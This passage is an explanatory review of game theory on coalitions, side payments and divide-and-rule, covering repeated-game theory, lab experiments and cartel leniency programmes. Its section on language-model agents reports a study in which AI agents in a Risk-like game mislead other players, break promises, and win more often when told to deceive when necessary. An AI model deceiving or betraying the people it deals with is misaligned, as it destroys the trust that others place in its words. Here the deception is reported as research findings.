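Here vᵢ(a′) is member i's payoff from the move this period, and Uᵢ is the member's average payoff if everyone follows the plan from then on. Ali and Liu call a plan a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no member or subgroup can profitably block it at any point, including in the middle of a punishment. The plan therefore cannot rely on threats that the players would refuse to carry out.

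If δ is 0, players care only about the present, and the stable arrangements are those in the core. Repeating a core arrangement forever is also stable for any δ, because players keep to it without any threat of punishment.

The definition lets a departing subgroup agree only on what to do now, whereas Aumann's strong equilibrium, applied to repeated games, also lets subgroups commit to long-term plans that their members would later want to abandon. However, the definition counts moves that part of the departing subgroup might immediately upset. Ali and Liu therefore also tried a version of the coalition-proof test, which excludes such moves, and found that this did not change what patient players can sustain.

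### Punishing one member of the group

Bella was a scapegoat because she alone would have suffered for a move that she and Carol made together. Ali and Liu show that this method works very generally. A subgroup leaves only if all its members gain, so deterring one of them is enough. Under the plan, every subgroup that might leave has a designated scapegoat. If the subgroup leaves, the others treat the scapegoat as if she had left alone and pardon the rest of the subgroup.

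They can then use a method that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin developed in 1986 for deterring individuals. For a time, the others hold the offender to the lowest payoff they can force on her, and then they move to an arrangement designed to be bad for her in particular. Any player who refuses to help punish her is punished next, so everyone has a reason to take part.

When players are patient and no two of them have fully aligned interests, deterring groups is therefore no harder than deterring individuals. They can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player, even if the core is empty.

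Scapegoating fails only against players whose interests coincide completely, which means that one player's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. Suppose two players get 1 each if they both cooperate and nothing otherwise. If neither cooperates, neither can gain by changing alone, so in the usual theory of repeated games they could be stuck at 0 for ever. As a pair they can escape. Let w be the lowest average payoff that any stable plan gives them. By cooperating now, they would each get 1 today and at least w later, so the plan is stable only if

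w ≥ (1 − δ) + δw,

which requires w to be at least 1. No punishment can hold them below that, because none can hurt one of them and spare the other.

Even the slightest difference in interests removes this protection. If one player loses a tiny amount in one of the outcomes without full cooperation and the other gains the same amount, a stable plan can keep a patient pair's payoffs close to 0. Two players can lack this protection even if they rank every outcome in the same order, because the sizes of their gains may differ. An offerer and the member it tries to buy will rarely have interests that close, so they should be easy to separate.

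### Why threats that hurt everyone fail

The best-known punishment in repeated games is grim trigger, in which everyone cooperates until somebody defects and then nobody ever cooperates again. Ali and Liu test it on this prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, which is no better than 2 in every period if δ is at least 1/3. So grim trigger deters individual players from defecting. But once the punishment begins, the two players can agree to cooperate for a period. Each then gets 2 instead of 0, and their later payoffs cannot fall below what the plan already gives them. They would therefore abandon the punishment, and a player who foresees this has no reason to fear it.

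The same problem arises in any symmetric game if all players must behave alike, whatever has happened before. Ali and Liu prove that such a plan can be stable only if the best symmetric outcome is already in the core, in which case no threat is needed. In the earlier two-member example, A and B cannot use the threat of a permanent breakup to deter each other from taking offers. Each would get 3 by holding again and only 2 by staying apart, so they would reunite.

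A punishment that treats the players differently does work in the prisoner's dilemma. If player 1 defects, player 1 must cooperate in the next period while player 2 defects, and then both cooperate again.

- Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the next period, getting −1 instead of 2. This deters player 1 if δ is at least 1/3.
- If player 1 refuses to accept the punishment, it starts again in the next period. Refusing also gains 1 now and loses 3 later.
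- The two could agree to skip the punishment, but player 2 would then get 2 instead of 3, and so has no reason to agree.

This requires no more patience than grim trigger. In a cartel, a firm that had sold too much could give up some sales to the others for a while.

### An offer that everyone can see

The rest of the departing group could try to defeat scapegoating by compensating the scapegoat with a side payment. Whether this works depends on who sees the payment.

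Ali and Liu consider a firm that buys up to 10 units of a good in each period from two suppliers. Each unit is worth 1 to the firm and costs nothing to make, so the three have 10 to share. In a single period, the core gives all 10 to the firm, because the firm is indispensable and neither supplier is.

The suppliers would like to hold out for more. Suppose the plan gives 4 to the firm and 3 to each supplier, and δ is 2/3. The suppliers are the alliance, and the firm is an offerer that can propose a separate deal to either of them. If everyone sees the terms of such a deal, the plan can respond to them:

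- If the firm gets 4 or more from the deal, the division returns to the core for good, with 10 for the firm and nothing for the suppliers.
- If the firm gets less than 4, everyone ignores the deal and goes back to 4, 3 and 3.

In the first case, the supplier that makes the deal gets at most 6 now and nothing later. That is worth 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average, which is less than 3, so the supplier refuses. In the second case, the firm loses money now and gains nothing later, so the firm refuses. No split of the 10 is therefore acceptable to both.

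The punishment gives the firm, which made the offer, 10 in every later period, and it ruins the supplier that stayed loyal. It still works, because the firm can't make a deal by itself.

Ali and Liu prove that when payments are visible, patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each of them more than the others could hold them to. With payments, this also includes players with otherwise identical interests, because their interests differ once one can pay the other, and everyone can see how they divide the gains.

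### When the payment is secret

Suppose supplier 2 can see that the firm and supplier 1 have made a separate deal, but not who paid whom. The plan can no longer depend on the deal's terms, so suppose any separate deal returns the division to the core for good. The firm can hand supplier 1 the whole 10 today. Supplier 1 then gets 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 on average, which is more than 3. The firm gets nothing today and 10 in every later period, an average of 6.67, which is more than 4. Both gain from the deal, so the punishment doesn't deter them.

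Ignoring separate deals would not help either, because the pair could then split today's 10 into, say, 5.5 for the firm and 4.5 for supplier 1, and lose nothing later.

No other punishment works. Take any plan, and let m be the lowest average total that the firm and supplier 1 get under it after any course of events. Suppose they are at that low point. If they make a separate deal, they get 10 between them now and at least m later, whatever the plan prescribes. The deal is therefore worth at least

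10(1 − δ) + δm

to them, which is more than m if m is below 10. They can use a secret payment to divide the gain so that both are better off, and nobody else can react to a payment they don't see. A stable plan must therefore give this pair 10. By the same argument, it must give 10 to the firm and supplier 2. Since there is only 10 to share, neither supplier can get anything.

Greater patience doesn't protect the suppliers. It raises the compensation a supplier wants for losing its 3 a period, but it also raises the amount the firm will pay to increase its own share from 4 to 10. If any separate deal leads back to the core, the supplier accepts a single payment of more than 3/(1 − δ), and the firm will pay up to 6/(1 − δ).

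| δ | Most a supplier can get from a visible deal, on average | Lowest secret payment a supplier accepts | Highest secret payment the firm would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 300 | 600 |

The general theorem treats any subgroup that can make secret payments as if it were a single player. Such a subgroup C must get a total of at least

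min over a of [ max over a′ of Σ vᵢ(a′) ],

where the sum covers the members of C, a is any arrangement the plan might prescribe, and a′ is any arrangement C can bring about by blocking a. In other words, the subgroup gets at least what it could secure by making its best reply to the arrangement that is worst for it. This holds for every value of δ. Patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives more than this minimum to each such subgroup, and more than the individual minimum to each player.

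In the majority game, any two of three members can take a prize of 10. Patient members can sustain an equal three-way split if payments are visible, even though the core is empty. But if every pair can pay secretly, a stable plan must give every pair 10, as the core requires. No split can do this, so no plan is stable, however patient the members are.

Ali and Liu also study repeated negotiations in which some players have a veto. In a single round, the core gives the veto players the whole surplus. Repetition makes more equal divisions possible, but secret side payments return the whole surplus to the veto players.

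### Who gains when wages are public

The main application is to the labour market. Firms bid for workers in each period, and a firm can poach workers by offering them better terms. Ali and Liu prove that if only the firm and its workers know the wages, the stable outcomes are exactly those in the core, whatever the value of δ. If everyone can see past wages, patient players can sustain any feasible division in which everyone gets something.

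Suppose that the workers are interchangeable, that each additional worker adds less than the one before, and that it would be wasteful for one firm to employ them all. With private wages, every worker then gets the same amount. It lies between what the last worker adds and what one more worker would add. Here are two made-up markets with four workers each:

| | Value added by each worker | Value a fifth would add | Total | Workers' share, private wages | Firms' share, private wages |
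|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value falls slowly | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 6 | 34 | 24 to 28 | 6 to 10 |
| Value falls quickly | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 2 | 28 | 8 to 16 | 12 to 20 |

In the market where value falls slowly, firms compete hard for workers and have the most to gain from publishing wages. Once wages are public, firms can agree to pay little and not to poach, since any poaching will set off a wage war. Where value falls quickly, workers have more to gain from public wages. They can bargain together for high wages, and each worker turns down a poacher's offer because accepting it would end the high wages for good. Workers also gain from public wages if there are more of them than useful jobs, because when wages are private, competition drives their pay down to the least they would accept.

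Secret offers therefore break up agreements among employers as well as among workers, and the other side benefits in each case. The model doesn't predict which side will succeed in organising if wages become public. Almost any division is then possible, including the one that private wages would have produced. Ali and Liu note that transparency leaves workers worse off in a bargaining model by Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson (2023).

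### Why secrecy hurt the offerer before and helps it here

Secrecy often hurt the offerer in one-time dealings, because members sign cheaply only if they know that others have signed or are about to. It helps in the supplier example, because the remaining members can't punish a defector if they don't know who was paid. An offerer that approaches members in turn can get both benefits by publishing the signatures and hiding the prices. This is harder if it makes all its offers at once, because member 3 signs for nothing only if it can see that the others have offers good enough to accept.

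The three-member alliance shows when each kind of secrecy matters. Suppose the alliance earns each member 12 per period, a signature now lasts one period, and the offerer gains G in each period when two or more members sign.

When G is 20, the offerer and two members cannot jointly gain by breaking the alliance, because the two members would give up 24. Secret payments do not threaten the alliance. In the one-time version, the offerer succeeded only by letting member 2 see that member 1 had left.

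With a G of 30, the offerer and any two members gain 6 between them by breaking the alliance. If payments are visible, patient members can use scapegoats to prevent this and keep nearly all of their 36. If payments are secret, the offerer and any two members must get at least 30 in total. Write o for the offerer's average payoff and M for the three members' combined payoff. Adding up the three possible groups gives

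3o + 2M ≥ 90.

Since o + M cannot exceed 36, o must be at least 18. The alliance can survive only by giving the offerer at least half of what the alliance earns, so the offerer can profit from being able to pay secretly without breaking it up.

### When punishment depends on reports

Ali and Liu assume that everyone sees when a group has left the plan. In practice, people often learn about a defection from someone involved, who may lie. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2021) examines this problem in a setting where a principal, such as an employer, deals with a series of agents who each work for it only briefly. The agents talk to one another, so they can collectively punish a principal that cheats one of them.

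But agents can also use the communication that lets them punish a dishonest principal to extort money from an honest one. An agent can do no work, demand payment, and threaten to tell the other agents that the principal cheated. These threats can destroy cooperation completely.

Barron and Guo find that investigating the agents' work can deter extortion and restore some cooperation. So can a separate continuing relationship between the principal and each agent. Investigating the principal's behaviour typically doesn't help, probably because a principal who refuses to pay an extortionist looks the same as one who refuses to pay an honest worker.

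False reports would be especially dangerous in the supplier example. The punishment is a return to the core, which gives the firm 10 in every period. If the firm's word were enough to trigger it, the firm could announce a separate deal that never took place, and the suppliers would lose everything even though neither had done anything wrong. An alliance that punishes members for taking offers therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the offerer.

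### How much depends on the assumptions

Scapegoating requires the others to know who left. If Ann and Bella stop sharing and both live alone, the others need to know which of them walked out. In the supplier example, a separate deal is hard to hide because supplier 2 sells nothing that period. If the firm could hide the deal as well as the payment, it would not have to compensate supplier 1 for any punishment, so slightly more than the usual 3 would be enough. Secrecy can therefore do more damage than the theorem suggests, because in the theorem only the payments are secret.

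The positive results also depend on members being patient. With a δ of 0.4, a supplier that took 6 in a deal everyone could see would average 3.6, which is more than 3, so the punishment would fail. A government about to lose an election, or a firm close to bankruptcy, may put little weight on the future, so an offerer would do well to approach such a member first.

In their result on secret payments, Ali and Liu assume that value passes between players without loss and that a player can pay any amount at once. Both assumptions matter in the supplier example. At a δ of 0.9, the firm must pay more than 30 in a period when it takes in only 10, so it needs savings or credit. If it could pay no more than the 10 it takes in that period, the threat of returning to the core would deter any supplier with a δ of 0.7 or more.

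Losses in the transfer also protect the alliance. When δ is 2/3, supplier 1 must receive more than 9 to defect. A firm that can pay only 10 therefore cannot buy the defection if a tenth of the payment is lost, while a firm that can borrow fails only if at least half is lost. Little is lost when the payment is cash, but aid projects or favours may be worth much less to the recipient than they cost the offerer.

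Finally, Ali and Liu assume that players share an understanding of what will happen next and cannot jointly replace it with something they all prefer. This assumption matters little in the supplier example, because the firm would refuse to give up its 10 once the punishment had begun. In other settings, the players may be able to renegotiate. Watson and Miller (2026), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, model a group of insiders who negotiate the plan for everyone and revise it over time. The insiders' power comes entirely from their ability to coordinate what people do.

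## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

Most of the theory so far assumes that people care only about their own payoffs and correctly work out what the others will do. Economists have tested some of its predictions by having volunteers play the games for money.

### A seller and two buyers

The smallest version of the exclusive-contract game has one seller and two buyers. A rival can enter only if both buyers stay free, so a single signature keeps it out. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, used these payoffs, where x₁ and x₂ are the payments that the seller offers and buyer 1's payoff comes first:

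| | Buyer 2 signs | Buyer 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 signs | 165 + x₁, 165 + x₂ | 165 + x₁, 165 |
| Buyer 1 refuses | 165, 165 + x₂ | 500, 500 |

The seller gets 50 if both buyers refuse, and otherwise 500 minus whatever it pays them. Keeping the rival out gains the seller 450 before payments and costs each buyer 335, so the seller can afford to compensate one buyer in full but not both. If it has to offer them the same amount, it can succeed only when they fail to coordinate on refusing. If the offers can differ, it can pay one buyer 336 and should always succeed.

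Landeo and Spier had already run a game of this kind, with different payoffs and only four payments for the seller to choose from. In some sessions the seller had to make the buyers equal offers, and in some the buyers could exchange non-binding messages before deciding. When the buyers could not exchange messages, unequal offers kept the rival out no more often than equal ones, according to Boone and colleagues.

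Whether offers were equal or unequal mattered when buyers could talk to each other. Buyers who received equal offers used the messages to agree to refuse, so sellers succeeded less often and had to offer more. Sellers who could make unequal offers to buyers who talked used divide-and-conquer more often, and they kept the rival out more often than sellers who had to make equal offers.

This fits the theory, since talking can solve the buyers' coordination problem but gives a buyer no reason to refuse a payment larger than the rival's entry is worth to them. When buyers can't talk, they often fail to coordinate, so the seller has less need to offer that much.

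Landeo and Spier also found that, when buyers could talk, the seller succeeded more often if a participant chose the offers than if the experimenters fixed the payoffs. The standard theory doesn't explain this. Perhaps buyers took a deliberate offer as a sign that the seller expected it to work.

In a follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), Landeo and Spier added a fourth participant to play the rival. This person made no decisions, but letting them talk to the buyers helped the buyers coordinate on refusing and led the seller to make more generous offers. An outsider who benefits from an alliance can therefore help hold it together without paying anyone.

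The evidence on secret offers is harder to interpret. In a 2008 version of their first paper, Landeo and Spier reported that secrecy reduced the seller's power to exclude the rival profitably, as one would expect if divide-and-conquer offers stop working. Boone and colleagues also tested simultaneous secret offers. Their sellers kept the rival out about as often as with visible offers, and paid significantly less to do so than sellers who had to make equal offers. Boone and colleagues describe these results as very similar to Landeo and Spier's, but paying less for the same success rate seems like an advantage for the seller.

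### Approaching the buyers in turn

Boone and colleagues focused mainly on offers made one after the other. They recruited 198 students in Copenhagen in 2010, gave each a fixed role, and had them play one version of the game for twenty rounds. The groups changed at random after every round, so nobody could build a relationship with a particular partner.

| How the seller made offers | Rival kept out | Average payments when the rival stayed out | Seller's average profit | Buyers' combined profit |
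|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the same time | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Unequal, at the same time | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| In turn, first payment visible | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| In turn, first payment secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

In theory, the seller should succeed every time in the last three rows, and pay no more than 1 in the last two. Approaching the buyers in turn helped the seller, but the seller still had to pay a substantial amount. Being able to make unequal offers at the same time gave no significant advantage over making equal ones.

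When the seller made equal offers, only 35% of buyers signed. The seller still kept the rival out more than half the time, because one signature was enough.

Sellers who could make unequal offers at the same time used divide-and-conquer in only 27% of cases. It earned them 119 on average, compared with 183 for all other pairs of offers. Divide-and-conquer at a price of 336 would have earned 164 if it always succeeded, but buyers accepted only 71% of offers above 335.

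When sellers approached the buyers in turn, the first buyer almost never accepted a payment of 35 or less. The average offer to that buyer was 182 or 186, depending on whether the second buyer could see it. Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other person rejects the proposal. People often reject small shares in that game.

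Given how the others played, first buyers also had a more practical reason to refuse small payments. In theory, a first buyer signs for almost nothing because the seller is certain to sign the second buyer after a refusal. In the experiment, sellers responded to a refusal by offering the second buyer more than 335 points in only 64% of cases when the first payment was visible and 55% when it was secret, and second buyers turned down at least a quarter of those offers. Overall, a refusal by the first buyer let the rival in 49% of the time with visible payments and 57% with secret ones. Refusing was therefore worth an average of 164 points to the first buyer with visible payments and 191 with secret ones, about as much as the typical offer.

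The small stakes matter most for the second buyers. When the first buyer refused and the second accepted, sellers paid the second about 350 points on average, 15 more than the buyer's loss. Since 500 points were worth 10 Danish kroner, a second buyer who turned down such an offer gave up about four euro cents. Doing so saved the other buyer 335 points and cost the seller 100. Fewer people might refuse if it cost them thousands of euros, and first buyers would then have less reason to refuse too.

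Experience may also bring behaviour closer to the theory. When the first payment was visible, the seller's costs fell by around 2 points a round but were still well above zero after twenty rounds.

Hiding the first payment made no significant difference to how often the seller succeeded. This agrees with the theory, because the second buyer could still see whether the first had signed. But the experiment doesn't test whether secret payments make punishment ineffective in a lasting relationship, since the groups changed every round.

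An earlier experiment by Boone and colleagues (2009) gave a different result. Everyone played the game with equal offers first, and approaching buyers in turn increased exclusion only when the first payment was secret. The researchers suspect that buyers who had done well in the opening game expected more and resisted longer. If so, an alliance's past success may make it harder to break, though the researchers consider the 2011 data more reliable.

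The published version, *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), reports that the theory fits the results much better if it allows the probability that a buyer signs to rise gradually with the payment. In the standard theory, every buyer refuses below a certain payment and accepts above it.

### A leader and two subjects

In the exclusion game, one buyer's signature is enough to hurt both buyers. The political scientist Barry Weingast studied a game in which two subjects can defend themselves against a leader only by acting together. The leader can take from one subject and share some of the proceeds with the other. The payoffs below are for the leader, subject A and subject B, in that order.

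| Leader's choice | Neither subject resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|
| Takes from nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A and shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

The subjects are the alliance, and the leader is the offerer. A subject who resists loses 1, and resisting alone changes nothing else. When the leader takes 6 from A, half is wasted, the leader keeps 2, and B receives 1 as a side payment.

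B does best by keeping quiet, which brings in 9 whatever A does, while resisting brings in 7 or 8. A can foresee this and gives up too, since resisting alone would leave A with 1 instead of 2. In a single round, the leader should therefore always take from someone. (B would have a reason to keep quiet even without the side payment, because staying out of a fight over A's property would leave B with 8 and joining it only 7.)

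*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that talk helped subjects, even though it should not help selfish ones, because one subject has no reason to believe the other's promise to resist. Leaders left both subjects alone 7% of the time when the subjects could not talk, and 25% to 37% of the time when they could, depending on whether they talked before or after the leader acted. Subjects sent different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used those messages to decide whom to take from.

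Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, then studied what happens when the same people meet repeatedly. They analysed data from 522 participants at universities in the United States and Australia, including 144 from the 2007 experiments. When communication was allowed, each subject could send the other one message, which the leader could not see, about whether they intended to resist.

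The next table leaves out the first twenty rounds of each session. It gives joint resistance as a share of the leader's attempts to take from one subject.

| How long groups stayed together | Leader takes, no talk | Leader takes, with talk | Joint resistance, no talk | Joint resistance, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
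| Until a die roll ended the game, 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Leaders took less often when subjects could talk, however long the groups stayed together. Repetition without talk did no better than talk without repetition.

The payoffs help explain why leaders kept trying. A leader gets 8 if the attempt succeeds, 0 if both subjects resist, and 6 for leaving them alone. In any single round, an attempt has a higher expected payoff than leaving them alone unless the chance of joint resistance is 25% or more. The average rate of joint resistance passed that level in only one of the eight cases. The true risk was probably higher in groups that were good at resisting, because leaders there had often stopped trying and were no longer counted.

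### What the beneficiary says

The message that mattered was the one from the subject who stood to gain. Adding up the cases from all the versions with talk gives these figures:

| Who announced that they would resist | Cases | Both subjects then resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

In about a third of the cases, beneficiaries announced that they would resist, even though resisting would cost them money. Cason and Mui explain this by supposing that some people dislike the leader's behaviour enough to pay to stop it, while others care only about their own earnings. Neither subject knows which kind of person the other is. A beneficiary who wants the leader to fail has good reason to say so, because the victim will then join in, while a selfish beneficiary has nothing to gain by pretending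 to want the same.

Resisting also cost little in this experiment. Participants in the United States typically earned US$25 to US$40 for around 50 rounds, so the 2 points that a beneficiary gave up by joining a successful resistance were probably worth less than 50 cents. The experiment shows that some people will pay a little to help someone the leader has singled out, but it didn't test how many would risk their job or their safety to do so.

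*Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) replaced each individual player with a group and found that leaders took from subjects, and subjects resisted, at the same rates as when individuals played. This gives some support for applying the results to firms or parties, which also decide as groups.

### Why repetition did so little

Weingast argued that repetition could protect the subjects completely. In his equilibrium, everyone expects that if either subject fails to resist, the leader will take from both from then on. A beneficiary who doesn't resist gains 2 now and loses 6 in every later round, so resisting is better as long as the discount factor δ is at least 1/4. In the version that ended with a die roll, the chance of another round was 7 in 8, which is equivalent to a δ of 7/8. Leaders still took from someone in 87.9% of rounds when the subjects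 couldn't talk.

The plan has the same weakness that Ali and Liu found in grim trigger. Once the leader starts taking from both subjects, both would gain by resisting together, since they would get 7 instead of 2. Participants seem to have noticed this. Leaders made nearly half of their attempts to take from both subjects in the first ten rounds, and met joint resistance 69% of the time. After that, leaders targeted only one subject in more than 95% of their attempts to take anything.

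Weingast's plan also doesn't account for leaders using repetition to make their own threats. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader took from subjects in at least six rounds, the beneficiary alone resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader made the beneficiary the next victim. When both subjects resisted in the first round, the leader targeted the beneficiary in 10 of 13 cases. This resembles the scapegoating that can hold an alliance together, except that the leader uses it here to break one up.

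If the other subject turns out to be selfish, a beneficiary who resists may become the victim for the rest of the game and get no help. Cason and Mui found that successful resistance was more common in the first three rounds with a given group than later. By then, subjects had either convinced the leader to stop or given up.

To test whether fear of retaliation was the reason, the researchers ran more eight-round games in which they shuffled the subjects' labels every round. The leader could still see that a beneficiary had resisted, but could not identify that person in the next round. When subjects could not talk, shuffling the labels raised the rate at which beneficiaries resisted from 12.8% to 30.2%, and the rate of joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%. This increase in joint resistance was larger than the one from letting subjects talk, which raised the rate to 16.0% in games of the same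 length.

Sessions varied widely around the averages. In the 50-round games with talk, leaders chose to take in 10% of rounds in one session and 94% in another. The rules were identical, so much of the difference must have come from who happened to take part and how the first few rounds went. Such variation is expected in a game with several equilibria, but it makes a particular group's behavior hard to predict.

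In these games, the leader's payment to the beneficiary was fixed at 1 and visible to everyone. This also left out one of the most damaging possibilities in the theory, that the leader could secretly offer more. A larger secret payment might have bought off some of the beneficiaries who resisted.

### Language-model agents

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of the board game Risk in which players can make secret deals and break them. Four players compete on a map of 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions on opposite corners of the map, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border and the actions that they take or that others take against them.

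On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of at most eight messages. Players can share information, promise not to attack, or agree to place troops on each other's territory. The rules don't enforce these promises. In one game, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted more help, and then betrayed Blue to win.

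The researchers argue that in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, skill at planning moves matters more than skill at cooperating. They wanted a game that depended more on dealing with others.

The researchers tested agents built on six language models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT 5.2, GPT 4.1 Mini, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Forty students and staff from the University of California, Berkeley, played a total of 82 games, with one person against three of these agents in each game. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with an agent in the human's place. The "mixed agents" column below shows the average for agents drawn at random from the six.

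| | Humans | Mixed agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Humans bargained harder than the agents and gave away much less. The mixed agents closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations. Humans did so less often, though the paper reports their rate as 73.5% in one place and 83.5% in another.

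According to the paper's abstract, humans are significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents, but the results support this only in the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between humans and the mixed agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The humans also knew they were dealing with machines, and might have kept more of their promises to other people.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most agreements and also deceived more often than the mixed agents. A player can do both by misleading someone about its goals while keeping a promise not to attack. Keeping the promise may also require no sacrifice if the player didn't want to attack anyway. The researchers inferred deception from the agents' written reasoning, a method they could not use for human players.

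In further games from 162 starting positions, the researchers gave some agents new instructions or restrictions. Without these changes, the mixed agents won 22.2% of the games. An agent that could not negotiate won only 12.3%. Agents told to deal with a single opponent kept 77.0% of their agreements, up from 70.6%, but won 16.7% of their games. This drop in wins might be due to chance.

Agents told to deceive when necessary did better, winning 32.7% of their games. They sent a deceptive message in 83% of their negotiations but still kept 62.2% of their agreements. Agents told to bargain harder, or to ask for more troops, did almost as well without being told to lie, winning 30.9%.

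In the theory of repeated games, players can punish a traitor only if they know about the betrayal and have time to respond. Deception may have worked here because much of what happened was invisible to players who were not involved, and a well-timed betrayal could end the game. The deceivers were also playing against agents with no special instructions, and deception might work less well if everyone expected it.

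Like the firm in Ali and Liu's supplier example, a player in this game can secretly reward someone for turning on a partner, since troops sent to another player are a kind of side payment. But only one player can win, so every alliance must eventually end, whereas alliances in the theory can benefit all their members for as long as they last. The researchers also count broken agreements without separating those broken because a third player had offered something better. Measuring the effect of such offers would require a game that several players can win together, and a comparison of the same alliance with and without an outside offer.

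## Cartel leniency and divide-and-rule outside the laboratory

Price cartels are illegal in most countries, and competition authorities routinely make separate offers to cartel members. Under a leniency programme, an authority promises immunity from fines to the first member that confesses and supplies evidence against the others. The authority is the offerer, and the waived fine is the side payment. Every firm knows the terms, but a firm can accept in secret.

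The United States has had a cartel leniency programme since 1978, but at first officials decided case by case who would get amnesty. According to the Department of Justice, few firms applied and the programme exposed no international cartels. In 1993 the department made amnesty automatic for a firm that meets the conditions and comes forward before any investigation, so firms no longer had to guess whether the offer was binding. The European Union started its own programme in 1996. By 2024, there were leniency programmes in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

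### The race to confess

Suppose two firms run a cartel and the authority has just opened an investigation. If both keep quiet, the authority has a 30% chance of proving its case and fining each firm 200. Otherwise the cartel carries on and is worth another 100 to each. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing and the other pays 200. If both confess at once, each pays 100. Any confession ends the cartel. Each firm's expected payoffs are then:

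| | Other keeps quiet | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 10 | −200 |
| Confess | 0 | −100 |

Without leniency, a firm that confessed would always pay 200, so neither would confess. With leniency, the firms are in the same position as A and B in the two-member example. Both keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but each firm must be more than 91% sure that the other will keep quiet. If the chance of conviction rises to 35%, each firm expects to lose 5 if both keep quiet, and confessing is better whatever the other does.

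Before the investigation, when the chance of conviction might be only 10%, silence is worth 70 to each firm and 59% confidence is enough. The offer therefore works best on firms that already expect to be caught. In Motta and Polo's *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (2003), firms have no reason to confess if leniency ends once an inquiry opens. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications came after an investigation had begun.

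### How leniency can help a cartel

Leniency also makes collusion cheaper. In Motta and Polo's model, every firm that cooperates pays a reduced fine, even after an investigation has started. The firms can plan to collude, confess together whenever the authority investigates, pay the reduced fine and start colluding again.

Suppose collusion earns each firm an extra 20 a year, and the authority investigates one year in five and proves its case 60% of the time. With a fine of 200, each firm would pay an average of 24 a year, so collusion would be unprofitable. If every firm confesses when investigated and pays only 60, the average falls to 12. Even if each investigation also stops the collusion for a year, which costs each firm another 4 a year on average, collusion is still profitable.

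Giving immunity only to the first firm would solve the problem in this example. One firm would pay nothing and the other 200, so the average cost, including the interruption, would rise back to 24. But Motta and Polo found in an earlier version of their model that limiting leniency to the first firm made the policy worse.

They conclude that leniency is worthwhile overall for an authority that lacks the resources to prevent collusion. Confessions interrupt more cartels and shorten investigations, which leaves more resources for other cases. An authority with very few resources gains nothing from leniency, because firms that don't fear conviction won't confess.

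The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo pointed out that cartel members can also use leniency against each other. A firm whose partner secretly cuts prices can report the cartel and escape the fine. The threat of such a report may help the cartel by stopping members from cheating, but it won't work if the cheat reports first.

### Leniency in an experiment

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested these ideas with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Participants played in pairs, each choosing a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but if one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the one charging 7 earned 296 and the other earned 20. Each pair had an 85% chance of staying together for another round.

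Two participants formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, though they were free to break any agreement. One version had no antitrust law. In the others, an authority had a 10% chance of discovering a cartel in each round and fined each member 200. Participants could report their cartel secretly before they saw the other's price, or openly afterwards. With fines only, a participant who reported still paid the fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing, and in the reward version also received the other member's 200.

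| | No law | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds a pair spent in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per round that a member reported the cartel | none | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| How often members undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
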